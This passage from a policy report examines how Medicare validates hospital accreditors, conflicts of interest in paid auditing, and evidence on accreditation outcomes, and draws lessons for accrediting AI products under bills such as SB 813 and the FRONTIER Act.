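| All hospitals, 2019 | 42 of 48 | 88% | 75% to 94% |
| Home health agencies, 2019 | 7 of 8 | 88% | 53% to 98% |

Chance therefore cannot explain the high miss rates for hospitals. These intervals assume a random sample, but GAO found that CMS's method made some hospitals more likely to be selected than others, so the real uncertainty is somewhat greater.

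The objection is much stronger when CMS compares accreditors. In 2020 DNV's disparity rate was 67% and the Joint Commission's was 38%, but DNV's figure came from nine hospitals. The confidence intervals, 35% to 88% for DNV and 22% to 57% for the Joint Commission, overlap too much for a hospital to choose reliably between the two on these results.

A small sample makes the disparity rate less reliable, but the rate is as likely to be too low as too high. CMS is therefore mistaken when it says that smaller samples may lead to higher disparity rates. Its example is an accreditor that misses 12 deficient facilities, which gives a rate of 16% if state inspectors visit 77 facilities and 32% if they visit 38. The rate doubles only because the example keeps the number of missed facilities at 12 while halving the sample. In practice, half as many visits would turn up about half as many missed facilities.

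### From re-inspection to observation

CMS suspended the re-inspections on 4 March 2020 and has not resumed them. It paused the pilot of watching surveyors in August 2019 and restarted it in October 2023, with a national contractor doing the watching.

In February 2024 CMS proposed to use both re-inspection and observation. Re-inspections would have produced an "outcome disparity rate", calculated much like the old disparity rate, and observation would have produced a "process disparity rate". Most commenters on the validation proposals wanted CMS to phase out or abandon re-inspections, which they called burdensome and inaccurate. CMS withdrew the re-inspections and the outcome disparity rate in its final rule of June 2026, which takes effect on 16 June 2027, and adopted only observation and the process disparity rate.

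The new rate is the share of Medicare conditions that surveyors should have examined but that observers did not see them examine. If surveyors should have examined 100 conditions and observers saw them examine 75, the rate is 25%. An accreditor's overall rate is the average across the surveys CMS observes.

Observation has three advantages. Both teams see the same facility on the same day, so repairs and staff changes cannot affect the results. Observers can also see why surveyors miss something, which a comparison of two reports cannot show. Finally, the facility avoids a second full inspection.

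But the process disparity rate measures whether surveyors looked, not whether they reached the right conclusion. A surveyor could examine a hospital's infection control and overlook unsterilised instruments without affecting the rate. If an observer notices the instruments, CMS can settle the disagreement and act against the hospital, but the rule does not provide for publishing a rate of such misses. One accreditor also complained that observers in the pilot had marked it down for not using the methods the observers preferred. CMS allows accreditors to ask for a second review.

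Surveyors may also work harder when someone is watching. GAO warned about this in 2004, citing its earlier finding that state nursing home inspectors might be more attentive when federal staff observed them. CMS replies that it rarely saw the same surveyors twice during the pilot, so accreditors do not seem to have sent only their best teams. That does not answer the objection, because an average team can also be more careful than usual for a few days.

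The rule requires observation visits to be unannounced to the accreditor as well as to the facility. In the pilot, CMS told accreditors beforehand so that both teams could arrive together. CMS has not solved the scheduling problems and says it may have to use discretion in enforcing the requirement.

An accreditor that scores badly will have to send CMS a plan of correction within 10 business days, and CMS can publish the plan. CMS has not yet said what counts as a bad score. One commenter feared that publication would expose accreditors to lawsuits, but CMS answered that facilities need the information when they choose an accreditor.

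State inspectors will still investigate complaints at accredited facilities, and CMS will consider the results. But facilities that attract complaints are not a random sample, so the results cannot show how often accreditors miss faults in general. From June 2027, CMS will know more about how accreditors work, but it will have no regular estimate of how many serious faults they miss. A legislature that copied the new rule for AI would also lack such an estimate for AI accreditors.

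### A retest scheme for accredited AI

AI products are in some ways easier to re-examine than hospitals. An examiner can keep an exact copy of a system and run the same test on it months later. For scan readers, a validation scheme could work like this:

1. A public office collects chest scans that neither developers nor accreditors have seen, with diagnoses that later biopsies or follow-up have confirmed.
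2. When a developer applies for accreditation, it also gives the office a copy of the system, or keeps that version available on its own servers for retesting.
3. Each year the office chooses a random sample of these copies. It includes versions that the accreditor refused or sent back for correction.
4. The office's examiners test the copies against the accreditor's standard without knowing what the accreditor found.
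5. Reviewers compare the two sets of findings under written rules, and the accreditor can dispute their conclusions.
6. The office publishes each accreditor's disparity rate and miss rate, with the underlying counts and confidence intervals. It then replaces the scans it has used.

The scheme avoids several weaknesses of Medicare's re-inspections. The stored copy cannot change between the two examinations. Because the office retests the version that the developer first submitted, an accreditor gets credit for finding faults that the developer later fixed. The miss rate would therefore need a sample of the versions first submitted, and the disparity rate would need a sample of the versions that passed.

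Keeping the scans secret serves the same purpose as making a survey unannounced. If a developer knew which scans the office would use, it could train its system on them and pass without getting better at reading other scans. The office would need a steady supply of new scans with confirmed diagnoses, which are expensive.

Retesting would not find every kind of fault. It could show that a scan reader misses tumours on images from older scanners, but not that its developer ignores complaints from hospitals. To discover that, the office would need to inspect records or watch accreditors at work, as CMS now does.

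The hardest problem is the number of systems. The office can measure one scan reader quite precisely by testing it on many scans. If the reader misses 40 of 400 tumours, its error rate is 10%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. But more scans do little to help the office judge the accreditor, because the accreditor makes only one decision per system, to approve or refuse it.

Suppose an accreditor has approved a dozen AI models. The office retests the versions first submitted and finds that four had a serious fault and that the accreditor had caught only one of them. Its miss rate is 75%, but the confidence interval runs from 30% to 95%, so the accreditor could be fairly good or almost useless. Even if the office found no missed faults in the twelve, the chance of a missed fault in the next model could be as high as 22%. To estimate a miss rate to within 10 percentage points,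 the office might need about 96 faulty models. If 30% of submissions were faulty, it would have to retest 320.

A market with hundreds of specialised products might eventually produce enough results to judge each accreditor. The market for large general-purpose models probably never will, because few companies build them. Combining results over several years would help, but accreditors and their methods would change in the meantime. Combining results from several accreditors would show whether accreditors as a group find faults, but not which one to trust.

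The office could also plant faults by altering copies of a model, for example so that they perform badly on scans from older machines, and submitting them to the accreditor as if they were ordinary applications. It would then know for certain which copies were faulty, and could run as many trials as its budget allowed. But this would need a developer's help, and the office would learn less from ten altered copies of one model than from ten different models. Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than real ones.

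With only a dozen models, the office could retest them all. It would still know little about how good the accreditor was, but it could find serious faults the accreditor had missed in models hospitals were using.

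## Whether accreditors paid by those they examine are lenient

Examiners tend to report fewer faults when the companies they examine choose and pay them. The best evidence comes from an experiment with environmental auditors in India, and a large study of factory audits also supports this. American health-care accreditors have similar incentives and miss most of the serious deficiencies that state inspectors find. But the Medicare data cannot show whether fees are the reason, because poor training or rushed visits would produce the same miss rate.

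An accreditor's interests can affect its judgement through four channels:

- It depends on fees from the organisations it examines.
- Those organisations can switch to another accreditor if they dislike the result.
- It may sell them advice on how to pass.
- Its surveyors, managers or board members may work for them or own part of them.

Fees give an accreditor the most reason to be lenient when the organisations it examines can switch to another accreditor. A state driving-test centre also charges the people it examines, but they cannot threaten to go elsewhere. Selling advice to the organisations it examines can bias an accreditor in either direction. It might overlook a client's deficiencies to make its advice look effective, or exaggerate them to sell more advice.

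### The Joint Commission's consulting affiliate

A hospital can pay the Joint Commission to inspect it and pay the Commission's affiliate for help passing. The affiliate, Joint Commission Resources (JCR), is a non-profit body that dates from 1986 and gives hospitals technical advice, according to GAO's *Hospital Accreditation* (2006). Changes to the inspection can create business for JCR. When the Commission introduced a new inspection process in January 2004, JCR called it "a complete paradigm shift", according to a Senate Finance Committee release (2006).

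*Stark*, a Credentialing Resource Center news item on GAO's review, reports that nine of JCR's 17 directors also sat on the Commission's board. JCR managed all the Commission's publications and educational activities. The Commission gave JCR support services and some management oversight, but CMS had no oversight of JCR.

To protect the surveys, the Joint Commission and JCR relied on a firewall, a set of rules against sharing information about particular hospitals. Credentialing Resource Center's *GAO wants continued monitoring of Joint Commission/JCR firewall* explains that JCR was not supposed to tell the Commission which hospitals were its clients. A surveyor who does not know which hospitals have bought advice cannot favour them. Both bodies tightened the firewall from 2003, and GAO described their staff training, channels for reporting violations and monitoring. GAO saw progress but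 wanted the monitoring to continue, according to *Federal agency satisfied with association firewall* (2007).

GAO reviewed policies and procedures, so its review does not show whether JCR's clients had easier surveys. A firewall also does little about directors who sit on both boards, because they know that hospitals pay both organisations even if they never learn which hospitals do.

The Joint Commission (2019) defended accreditors' consulting work in comments to CMS, arguing that safer care for patients considerably outweighed a "small, residual perception of potential risk". The benefit may well be real, since a hospital that learns about a fault from a consultant can fix it before anyone gets hurt. But hospitals can buy similar help from a consultant who has no part in accrediting them. One accreditor told CMS that hundreds of its clients pass each year without buying its consulting.

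CMS had asked in December 2018 for information that could prove or refute its hypothesis that consulting clients got preferential treatment, after a Wall Street Journal article raised the issue. According to CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026), the 128 comments split about evenly on whether there was a conflict of interest. Most commenters who saw none were accreditors or facilities that used their consulting. The comments that CMS summarises contain arguments about incentives but no comparison of survey results for clients and other facilities, so the case for limiting consulting in Medicare rests more on a plausible incentive than on measured leniency.

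### What the 2026 rule restricts

The final text of the 2026 rule limits paid consulting that involves mock surveys, which are practice inspections. CMS defines "fee-based consulting services" as reviewing a particular facility through a simulated survey, with written findings and action to correct deficiencies before the real one. *Watching the Watchmen*, from the law firm Dinsmore, likewise mentions only mock surveys, whereas Fierce Healthcare's *CMS tightens oversight of accreditation facilities, limits fee-based consulting* describes limits on paid consulting in general. The published rule gives June 16, 2027 as the effective date for all of its provisions, although Fierce Healthcare reports that it took effect in June 2026 with the consulting limits delayed.

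From that date, an accreditor or its consulting arm may not sell a mock survey to a facility it accredits:

- before the facility's initial accreditation survey is complete;
- in the 12 months before the next scheduled re-accreditation survey;
- in response to a complaint that the accreditor has received about the facility.

The rule has several exceptions. An accreditor may sell mock surveys during the 24 months after each accreditation survey. It may also sell them after a state agency has investigated a complaint and found a serious deficiency, provided the work addresses only what the state found. It may sell them to any facility it does not currently accredit, and it may provide free consulting at any time. CMS warned accreditors not to recover the cost of free education through higher accreditation fees, but such increases would be hard to detect.

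These exceptions weaken the limits in two ways. CMS notes that accreditors generally re-survey facilities every 32 to 36 months. If the next survey comes after 32 months, the permitted 24 months leave a gap of only eight months, not 12. The exception for facilities that the accreditor does not accredit could also undermine the ban before an initial survey, since a facility awaiting its first survey has no accreditation yet. In explaining its proposal, CMS says the ban starts on the day the facility signs an accreditation contract. On that reading, an accreditor could still sell a mock survey to a prospective client the week before the client signed.

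When one accreditor asked about its consulting on marketing and growth, CMS replied in its commentary that this would create a conflict of interest and fall under the rule. But the definition CMS adopted covers only simulated surveys, so a court might decide that the rule doesn't apply to such consulting.

CMS considered firewalls insufficient on their own, because a conflict could affect the accreditation decision even if it never affected the survey. It still requires them, so accreditors must run consulting through a separate division or company with its own staff, and surveyors may not market it to the facilities they accredit. An accreditor that breaks the consulting limits can face a review or lose its recognition.

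The rule also addresses personal ties. CMS had recently found two cases in which a surveyor worked for a facility that the same accreditor was accrediting. In one, the surveyor held an administrative post at a rehabilitation facility, and the accreditor had not told CMS. Under the new rule, an accreditor's owners, surveyors and other employees may not take part in surveying a facility if they or a close relative have had a tie to it in the past two years. CMS originally wanted surveyors' declarations of interest every year, but agreed to receive them only on request and when an accreditor applies for recognition.

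The exclusion does not mention board members, although CMS observes that most have ties to facilities their organisation accredits. Many are senior managers of such facilities. A board member who never sees a survey report can still influence budgets, the length of surveys and the choice of chief executive.

The rule limits one extra source of accreditors' income but leaves the main one alone. Facilities will still choose and pay their accreditor, and will be free to leave it. CMS writes that an accreditor's business model "is geared toward retention of its accredited providers and suppliers". Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, is stricter in a comparable case. An organisation may not review the quality of a Medicaid health plan for a state if it has privately accredited that plan in the previous three years.

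The new rule could at least help researchers test whether accreditors favour their consulting clients, because it requires accreditors to give CMS, on request, the clients' names and the dates of the consulting and the surveys. But if clients had fewer recorded deficiencies than similar facilities, the reason might be that the consulting worked. To distinguish favouritism from good advice, CMS would have to re-inspect both groups and compare how many deficiencies the accreditor had missed in each, and it has stopped doing routine re-inspections.

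### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on auditors' incentives comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants must have a private auditor measure their air and water pollution and report it to the state regulator. Ordinarily, each plant chose its auditor, agreed on a price and paid the auditor directly.

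Working with the regulator, the researchers studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected 233 of them for a reformed system, which ran for two years from 2009, and left the other 240 under the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient one or dismiss a strict one.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. It was high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
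3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of each auditor's measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), while the researchers' measurements put the share at 59%. The auditors therefore missed at least 88% of the violations. Many of their readings fell just below the legal limit. Careless measurement would have scattered the errors on both sides of it, so the auditors were probably inventing or adjusting results.

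The reform made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked in both groups at once reported more truthfully on the plants in the reformed group. These firms could evidently take accurate readings, but whether they reported them depended on the arrangement they worked under.

The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If plants' emissions followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would move a typical plant past about 8% of the others in a ranking by cleanliness. The dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from the regulator, made the largest cuts. In 2015 the regulator made random assignment part of its own audit scheme.

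The experiment cannot show which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. Auditors may have filed false reports mostly because plants could choose their auditor, in which case random assignment would have been enough. Or they may have lied because nobody checked their work, in which case back-checks might have worked even with plants still choosing and paying them. The higher fee may also have mattered, since an auditor who charges less than a measurement costs has to skip it. The bonuses came a year after the other changes, but by then auditors had also had a year's experience of back-checks, so comparing the two years does not isolate the effect of the bonuses.

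Some features of the Gujarat case would not carry over to AI. An auditor there measured a few quantities against fixed limits, so a second engineer could easily show that a reading was wrong. Much of an AI assessment depends on judgements, such as whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, and two honest examiners may disagree, so a lenient one would be harder to expose. Plants in Gujarat also faced a regulator that could shut them down. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can decline to make the corrections an IVO recommends without penalty, so more honest reports might change its behaviour less.

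### Factory audits and vehicle tests

Research on factory audits separates some of the influences that the Gujarat reform combined. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply large brands. The auditors checked for violations of labour standards, such as excessive working hours or unsafe conditions. The factory paid for some audits, and the brand that bought its goods paid for others.

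Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when a member of the audit team had audited the same factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men. Returning auditors could have reported fewer violations because they were familiar with the managers, or because they were reluctant to report a problem they had missed the first time.

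The study was observational, so some of the difference may reflect differences between the factories. Brands may pay for audits of the suppliers they worry about most, and those suppliers may really have more violations. The researchers adjusted for many differences between factories, but they could not adjust for everything a brand knew. Even so, the results agree with those from Gujarat, though they come from a different industry and dozens of countries.

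The findings on training and experience suggest that changing who pays accreditors would not make an unskilled examiner good at finding faults. A government that assigned examiners at random from a poorly trained pool would get independent reports that still missed many faults.

Vehicle inspections give the clearest evidence on what happens when customers can switch inspectors. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Toffel (2013) studied millions of emissions tests by private garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed vehicles more often and were more likely to lose a customer whose vehicle they failed. Drivers wanted a pass, so competition rewarded leniency. A legislature that licenses many AI accreditors to keep prices down could encourage the same kind of competition.

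### Whether reputation keeps accreditors strict

Accreditors reply that they have more to lose from a scandal than they could gain from pleasing one client. An approval is worth buying only if people trust it, and an accreditor that approves dangerous facilities will eventually lose that trust. Some commenters also told CMS that consulting brings in little money and that accreditors gain nothing from a client's success.

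The Joint Commission's size supports this reply. It has nearly 3,000 hospitals as clients, so losing one would shrink its client base by about 0.03%. It has little reason to risk its reputation for a single hospital, though large hospital chains have more bargaining power. A general reputation for harshness could hurt it far more, because many hospitals might leave at once.

Concern for its reputation keeps an accreditor strict only if its customers can see its mistakes and want strictness. Medicare keeps most survey reports secret, and a hospital that needs accreditation to get paid has a reason to prefer an easy survey. In 2021, seventeen years after a critical GAO report, the Joint Commission still accredited more than four-fifths of the hospitals with deemed status. Hospitals had other reasons to stay, such as the Commission's role in the training of doctors, but GAO's findings did not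 drive most of them away.

The factory audits suggest that reputation might work better at keeping auditors strict when whoever pays for the audit wants to know about problems. A brand wants to hear about child labour before a journalist finds it, so a reputation for thoroughness can win an auditor business. If hospitals chose and paid the accreditors of AI scan readers, they would have a similar interest in learning about missed tumours. That interest would weaken if the law excused a hospital from liability whenever it bought an approved system, or if the hospital had already decided which product it wanted.

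### Payment and immunity in the AI measures

LawAI points out that developers under the new AI measures would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. This is largely the arrangement that Gujarat's reform replaced.

California's SB 813 lets an IVO accept payment "at reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but not on terms that make the payment or its amount depend on the results. In the text that GovBuddy reproduces, this is one of the criteria the state must consider when it designates IVOs. The IVO must also be independent of the company in its operations and management. The state's procedures must treat conflicts of interest as possible grounds for suspension.

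The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, has a similar payment clause for the annual audits of whether large developers follow their own safety plans. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The bill has no such clause for the IVOs that judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are adequate. It requires the Commerce Department to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding, and to license only organisations that have demonstrated their independence from the AI industry. The developer would still hire its own IVO.

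| Channel | Medicare rule from June 2027 | SB 813 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | The facility pays | The assessed company may pay, but not by result | The developer may pay auditors, but not by result; rules for IVOs to follow |
| Switching | Allowed | Allowed, and a company may go without an IVO | No limit on changing IVOs, but the largest developers must retain one |
| Consulting | Limits on mock surveys at certain times | No specific limit; the state must consider conflicts of interest | No specific limit; conflict rules to follow |
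| Staff and board ties | Two-year exclusion for owners and staff | No operational or management dependence | No mutual financial interests for auditors; IVOs must check their own staff and leaders for ties |

A ban on result-based payment is worth having, but it does little to remove the incentive to be lenient to keep a client. Suppose an IVO charges a developer $1 million a year, and its clients normally have a 90% chance of renewing each year. It can expect nine more years of fees. If a harsh report cuts the chance of the next renewal to 50%, it can expect only five. The report costs the IVO $4 million in expected income, even though the annual fee doesn't depend on the result.

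The pressure to be lenient would be strongest in frontier AI, because few companies meet the FRONTIER Act's threshold for very large developers. An IVO with three such clients would depend on each for about a third of its income, far more than the Joint Commission depends on any one hospital.

The bill gives an IVO some reasons to be strict. The IVO sends its reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes after seeing a finished draft. The lead assessor must sign a statement that the IVO has no conflicts of interest. An IVO can lose its licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction. The department can order extra assessments to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, and GAO would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the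 industry.

Lawsuits would add almost nothing to these incentives. The bill makes licensed IVOs immune from claims over catastrophic harm from models they have assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury that an IVO caused through wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed the bill and the department's rules cannot be guilty of wilful misconduct. An IVO would therefore owe victims nothing if it was merely careless, and nothing for damaged property even if it was dishonest. SB 813 contains no comparable immunity.

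### Ways to reduce the conflict

A public office could assign accreditors instead of letting developers choose them. When a developer applied for approval of an AI system that reads medical scans, the office would pick an accreditor at random from those qualified to examine medical imaging. The developer could object only on stated grounds, such as the accreditor's ties to a competitor. This would stop developers from choosing a lenient accreditor or dismissing a strict one. But accreditors could no longer win clients by doing better work, so the office would have to judge their quality itself and give weak ones fewer cases. Random assignment would also change little if only two accreditors could examine a type of system.

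Pooled fees would work well only if accreditors were also assigned. Developers would pay a fixed amount into a fund, and the fund would pay the accreditor. If developers still chose their accreditor, it would need to please them to be paid again. Even then, a pool would stop accreditors from undercutting one another by testing less. The fund could also pay for checks on accreditors' work. With 40 examinations a year at $300,000 each, repeating four of them at the same cost would add $1.2 million, or 10%, to the fees.

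Blind re-examination makes leniency risky whoever pays the examiner. In the example of the harsh report, the IVO stands to lose $4 million by being honest. If losing its licence would cost it $40 million, a lenient report has to carry more than a 10% chance of that loss before honesty pays better. Re-examining one report in ten would not be enough, because the second examiner might miss the fault and the government might not revoke the licence. CMS refused none of the 65 applications it reviewed, which is a reason to doubt that a government would readily revoke a licence. Smaller penalties that the government was willing to use, such as fines or a temporary ban on new clients, might deter more.

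Rotation would address the familiarity that Short, Toffel and Hugill found. The simplest version changes the individual examiners and keeps the same accreditor. This prevents personal loyalty, but the accreditor still has an interest in renewal. A non-renewable term of, say, three years would remove that interest for that client. New examiners also have less reason to defend an earlier approval. But they need time to learn a complicated system, and a developer that chooses each new accreditor can still look for a lenient one.

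Liability would make an accreditor pay for its carelessness, but it deters less when the harm is rare. Suppose an IVO has $20 million in assets, and a lenient report on a frontier model earns it $4 million in extra fees. Even if victims could take all its assets, the expected loss would exceed the gain only if the chance of a successful suit were above 20%. Catastrophes are probably much rarer than that, so the FRONTIER Act's immunity removes only a weak deterrent, and the threat of losing its licence matters more to the IVO. Products such as scan readers miss tumours often enough to produce regular claims. Copying the immunity into a law on hospital AI would therefore do much more damage, because it would remove a deterrent that could work.

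## Whether accreditation goes with better results

Accredited organisations could get better results because the accreditor picks out those that were already good, or because the work of earning approval makes them better. A hospital choosing an AI scan reader needs only a reliable list of good products, even if accreditation never improves a product. A legislature that wants safer products overall also needs developers to fix or withdraw unsafe systems.

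Health-care research gives modest support to the first reason and less to the second. In Denmark, patients were somewhat less likely to die at hospitals that met all the standards, after researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were. American hospitals have slightly fewer deaths during the week of an inspection, but the effect does not last. In a randomised trial in Tanzania, a certification programme raised clinics' scores on the programme's standards but did not clearly improve their care.

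### Accredited and state-inspected hospitals

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected instead. The study used Medicare records of 4.2 million admissions in 2014, for 15 common medical conditions and six kinds of surgery. It counted deaths within 30 days of admission and unplanned returns to hospital within 30 days of discharge, and took patients' opinions from a national survey.

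Of the state-inspected hospitals, 93% had fewer than 100 beds and 62% were rural, compared with 36% and 11% of the accredited ones. The researchers therefore compared hospitals within the same region. They adjusted the death and readmission rates for patients' age, sex, illnesses and Medicaid eligibility, and for each hospital's size, ownership, location and teaching status. The table gives the adjusted results.

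| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% | −0.4 points (−0.8 to −0.1) |
| Deaths, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.0 points (−0.3 to 0.3) |
| Readmissions, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% | −0.8 points (−1.3 to −0.4) |
| Readmissions, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% | 0.3 points (−1.2 to 1.6) |
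| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 | −0.2 stars (−0.3 to −0.1) |

Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality, which is a little stronger than their figures support. Because they tested four main outcomes, they set a strict threshold for statistical significance. The difference in medical deaths did not meet it, though the death rates may still have differed. The best estimate is four fewer deaths per 1,000 medical patients at accredited hospitals, which would matter a great deal if accreditation caused it. But accredited hospitals tend to have more money, and the adjustment may not have removed the effect of that advantage. The study also provides little evidence about large hospitals, because only 76 of the state-inspected hospitals had 100 beds or more.

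Every hospital in the study was subject to inspection, by either a private accreditor or a state agency. The study therefore compares the two kinds of inspector, and neither did clearly better. It cannot show whether inspection itself works, because it would find no difference if accreditors and state agencies each prevented 1,000 deaths a year among similar numbers of patients, or if neither prevented any. An AI rule would often introduce an examination where there was none before, and the study does not test the effect of that change.

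The choice of accreditor made little difference either. Lam and colleagues found similar death and readmission rates at hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and by its competitors. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (2026) compares Joint Commission and DNV hospitals with national figures. Both groups did better than the national figures on several infection measures. Joint Commission hospitals also did better than those figures on several measures of death and readmission, but DNV hospitals did worse than them on fewer outcomes. Sample size may explain part of this, because the Joint Commission accredits far more hospitals, and even a small difference in either direction can be statistically significant in a larger sample.

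Pellegrini (2019) objected in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* that Lam and colleagues had used the wrong measures. His column appeared in the bulletin of the American College of Surgeons, which helped found the Joint Commission. He argued that accreditation cannot improve every aspect of quality, so researchers should study the outcomes it is designed to improve.

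Accredited hospitals tend to score better on measures that are closer to accreditors' standards. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) examined publicly reported measures of care for common diseases. Accredited hospitals scored marginally better, according to Lam and colleagues, although four of the study's five authors worked for the Joint Commission. *Strengthening organizational performance through accreditation research* reports that a European project found larger differences on 229 criteria of quality and safety. Accredited hospitals scored 66.9% on average, compared with 60.0% for hospitals with only a general quality-management certificate and 51.2% for those with neither.

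Such criteria probably overlap with what accreditors check, so preparing for an accreditation survey also helps a hospital meet the researchers' criteria. Pellegrini's objection is still fair for readmissions, which depend partly on what happens to patients at home. But an accreditor that wants researchers to use the right outcomes should name them in advance, so that it can't later pick whichever measure turned out well.

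### The week of an inspection

In *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) studied inspection at 1,984 hospitals that the Joint Commission surveyed between 2008 and 2012. To avoid comparing rich hospitals with poor ones, they compared Medicare patients admitted to each hospital during its survey week with those admitted to the same hospital in the three weeks before and after.

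Of the 244,787 patients admitted in survey weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in other weeks. After adjusting for patients' characteristics, the difference was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or roughly 290 fewer deaths. To test whether the drop was due to chance, the researchers shuffled the survey dates 1,000 times. The drop on the real dates was larger than 99.5% of the changes on the shuffled dates. At major teaching hospitals, the death rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93% in survey weeks.

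The fall in deaths encourages supporters of inspection because it suggests that hospitals can give safer care when they expect scrutiny. Miller writes in *Under Scrutiny* that the fall did not seem to come from the things inspectors concentrate on, such as hospital infections. The researchers thought general vigilance might explain it. Healthcare Dive reports an estimate that keeping up this vigilance all year could prevent 3,600 deaths at large teaching hospitals. In a statement to Becker's Hospital Review, the Joint Commission urged hospitals to work out what they do differently in survey weeks and keep doing it.

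A less favourable reading is that accreditation improves care mainly while surveyors are in the building. If they come for one week in three years, a gain of 0.12 percentage points in that week averages less than 0.001 points over the three years. But the study could not have detected a permanent benefit, because a hospital that accreditation made safer all year round would also be safer in the comparison weeks. Hospitals that guessed when surveyors were coming may also have started taking extra care early, which would make the measured effect too small.

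### Denmark's compulsory programme

Denmark put all its public hospitals through a national accreditation programme from 2009 to 2015. The accreditor graded the hospitals, so researchers could study whether those with better grades also had better results.

Falstie-Jensen's doctoral thesis, *Hospital accreditation* (2016), covers 276,980 patients at 31 hospitals, 11 of them fully accredited and 20 partially. At the fully accredited hospitals, 4.14% of patients died within 30 days, compared with 4.28% at the partially accredited ones, a difference that chance could explain. After adjustment for age, other illnesses, diagnosis and similar factors, the odds of death were 17% lower at the fully accredited hospitals (95% confidence interval 4% to 28%). Their patients also received more of the recommended care and went home slightly sooner.

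The mortality result depends heavily on the adjustment. The fully accredited hospitals may well have treated sicker patients, in which case the adjustment was right, but anything the records left out could change the result. The findings for single standards are even less certain. Among patients with acute critical conditions, the odds of death were about half as high at hospitals that met the standard for following up worrying observations. Only three hospitals had failed that standard, so something else about those three could explain the difference. Falstie-Jensen had worked for the Danish accreditor, which helped fund the research.

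Later results were also mixed. *Consecutive cycles of hospital accreditation*, by Falstie-Jensen, Bogh and Johnsen, found higher mortality and longer stays at hospitals that persistently met fewer standards. But *Consecutive cycles of accreditation and quality of in-hospital care*, by the same researchers, found that compliance in the second cycle alone was associated with better care, while compliance over two cycles was not.

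These studies test whether a good grade identifies a good hospital. *Improvement in quality of hospital care during accreditation* (2016) examines whether the programme made hospitals better. It uses a stepped-wedge design, in which organisations start a programme at different times. Those still waiting serve as a comparison group, so researchers don't credit the programme with improvements that were happening everywhere.

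The study followed 1.6 million steps of recommended care over 269 weeks. Care was improving before accreditation began, and any speedup during accreditation was small enough that it could be due to chance. But where hospitals had been missing their targets, the odds that a patient received the right care grew about 0.6% a week faster than before. Over a year, that would raise the share of patients receiving a treatment from 70% to about 76%, on top of the existing trend. After the survey, improvement continued more slowly.

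The article concludes that these results support accreditation. *Accreditation and the development of process performance measures* (2017), a thesis that includes the same research, concludes that compulsory accreditation did not improve care overall. Both conclusions are consistent with the figures, because the average effect was unclear and the improvement came where care had been poor. A minimum standard should help most where care is poor, so the results favour accreditation somewhat more than the average suggests.

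The thesis also examined an earlier voluntary scheme, in which hospitals without accreditation improved more on the main measure than accredited ones. They may have had more room to improve. Staff at one hospital said the compulsory programme took time away from patients and from other improvement work.

Denmark ended its accreditation programme for public hospitals in 2015, but the decision is weak evidence that the programme had failed. According to *Accreditation as a management tool* (Ellis, Nicolaisen and colleagues, 2020), critics objected to the time and money it took. The politicians who ended it said that it had improved care and that hospitals now needed a scheme with less documentation. Ellis and colleagues surveyed hospital managers in 2016, and about half replied. Of those who replied, 73% agreed that the programme supported patient safety, but only 42% agreed that it helped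 to improve care. These opinions don't show whether patients benefited, but they suggest that managers found the programme more useful for organising work than for treating patients.

### South Korea and Mexico

In South Korea, 30-day mortality among patients with heart attacks or strokes was lower after their hospitals gained accreditation than before, according to *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases*. This comparison is weak evidence on its own because treatment for these conditions may have been improving anyway.

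*Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* avoids that problem by comparing heart-attack patients across South Korean hospitals. Patients in accredited hospitals were somewhat less likely to die, even though they had more other illnesses and more often arrived through the emergency room. They did not have fewer readmissions or shorter stays.

The Mexican results are less favourable. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* (2024) followed hospitals over time and used a control group. One measure of bloodstream infections improved after accreditation, but the study found no significant gain overall and a possible rise in hospital deaths. Accredited hospitals may have begun to attract sicker patients, but the researchers doubted that this was the whole explanation, because deaths from heart attacks had risen too.

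### A randomised trial in Tanzania

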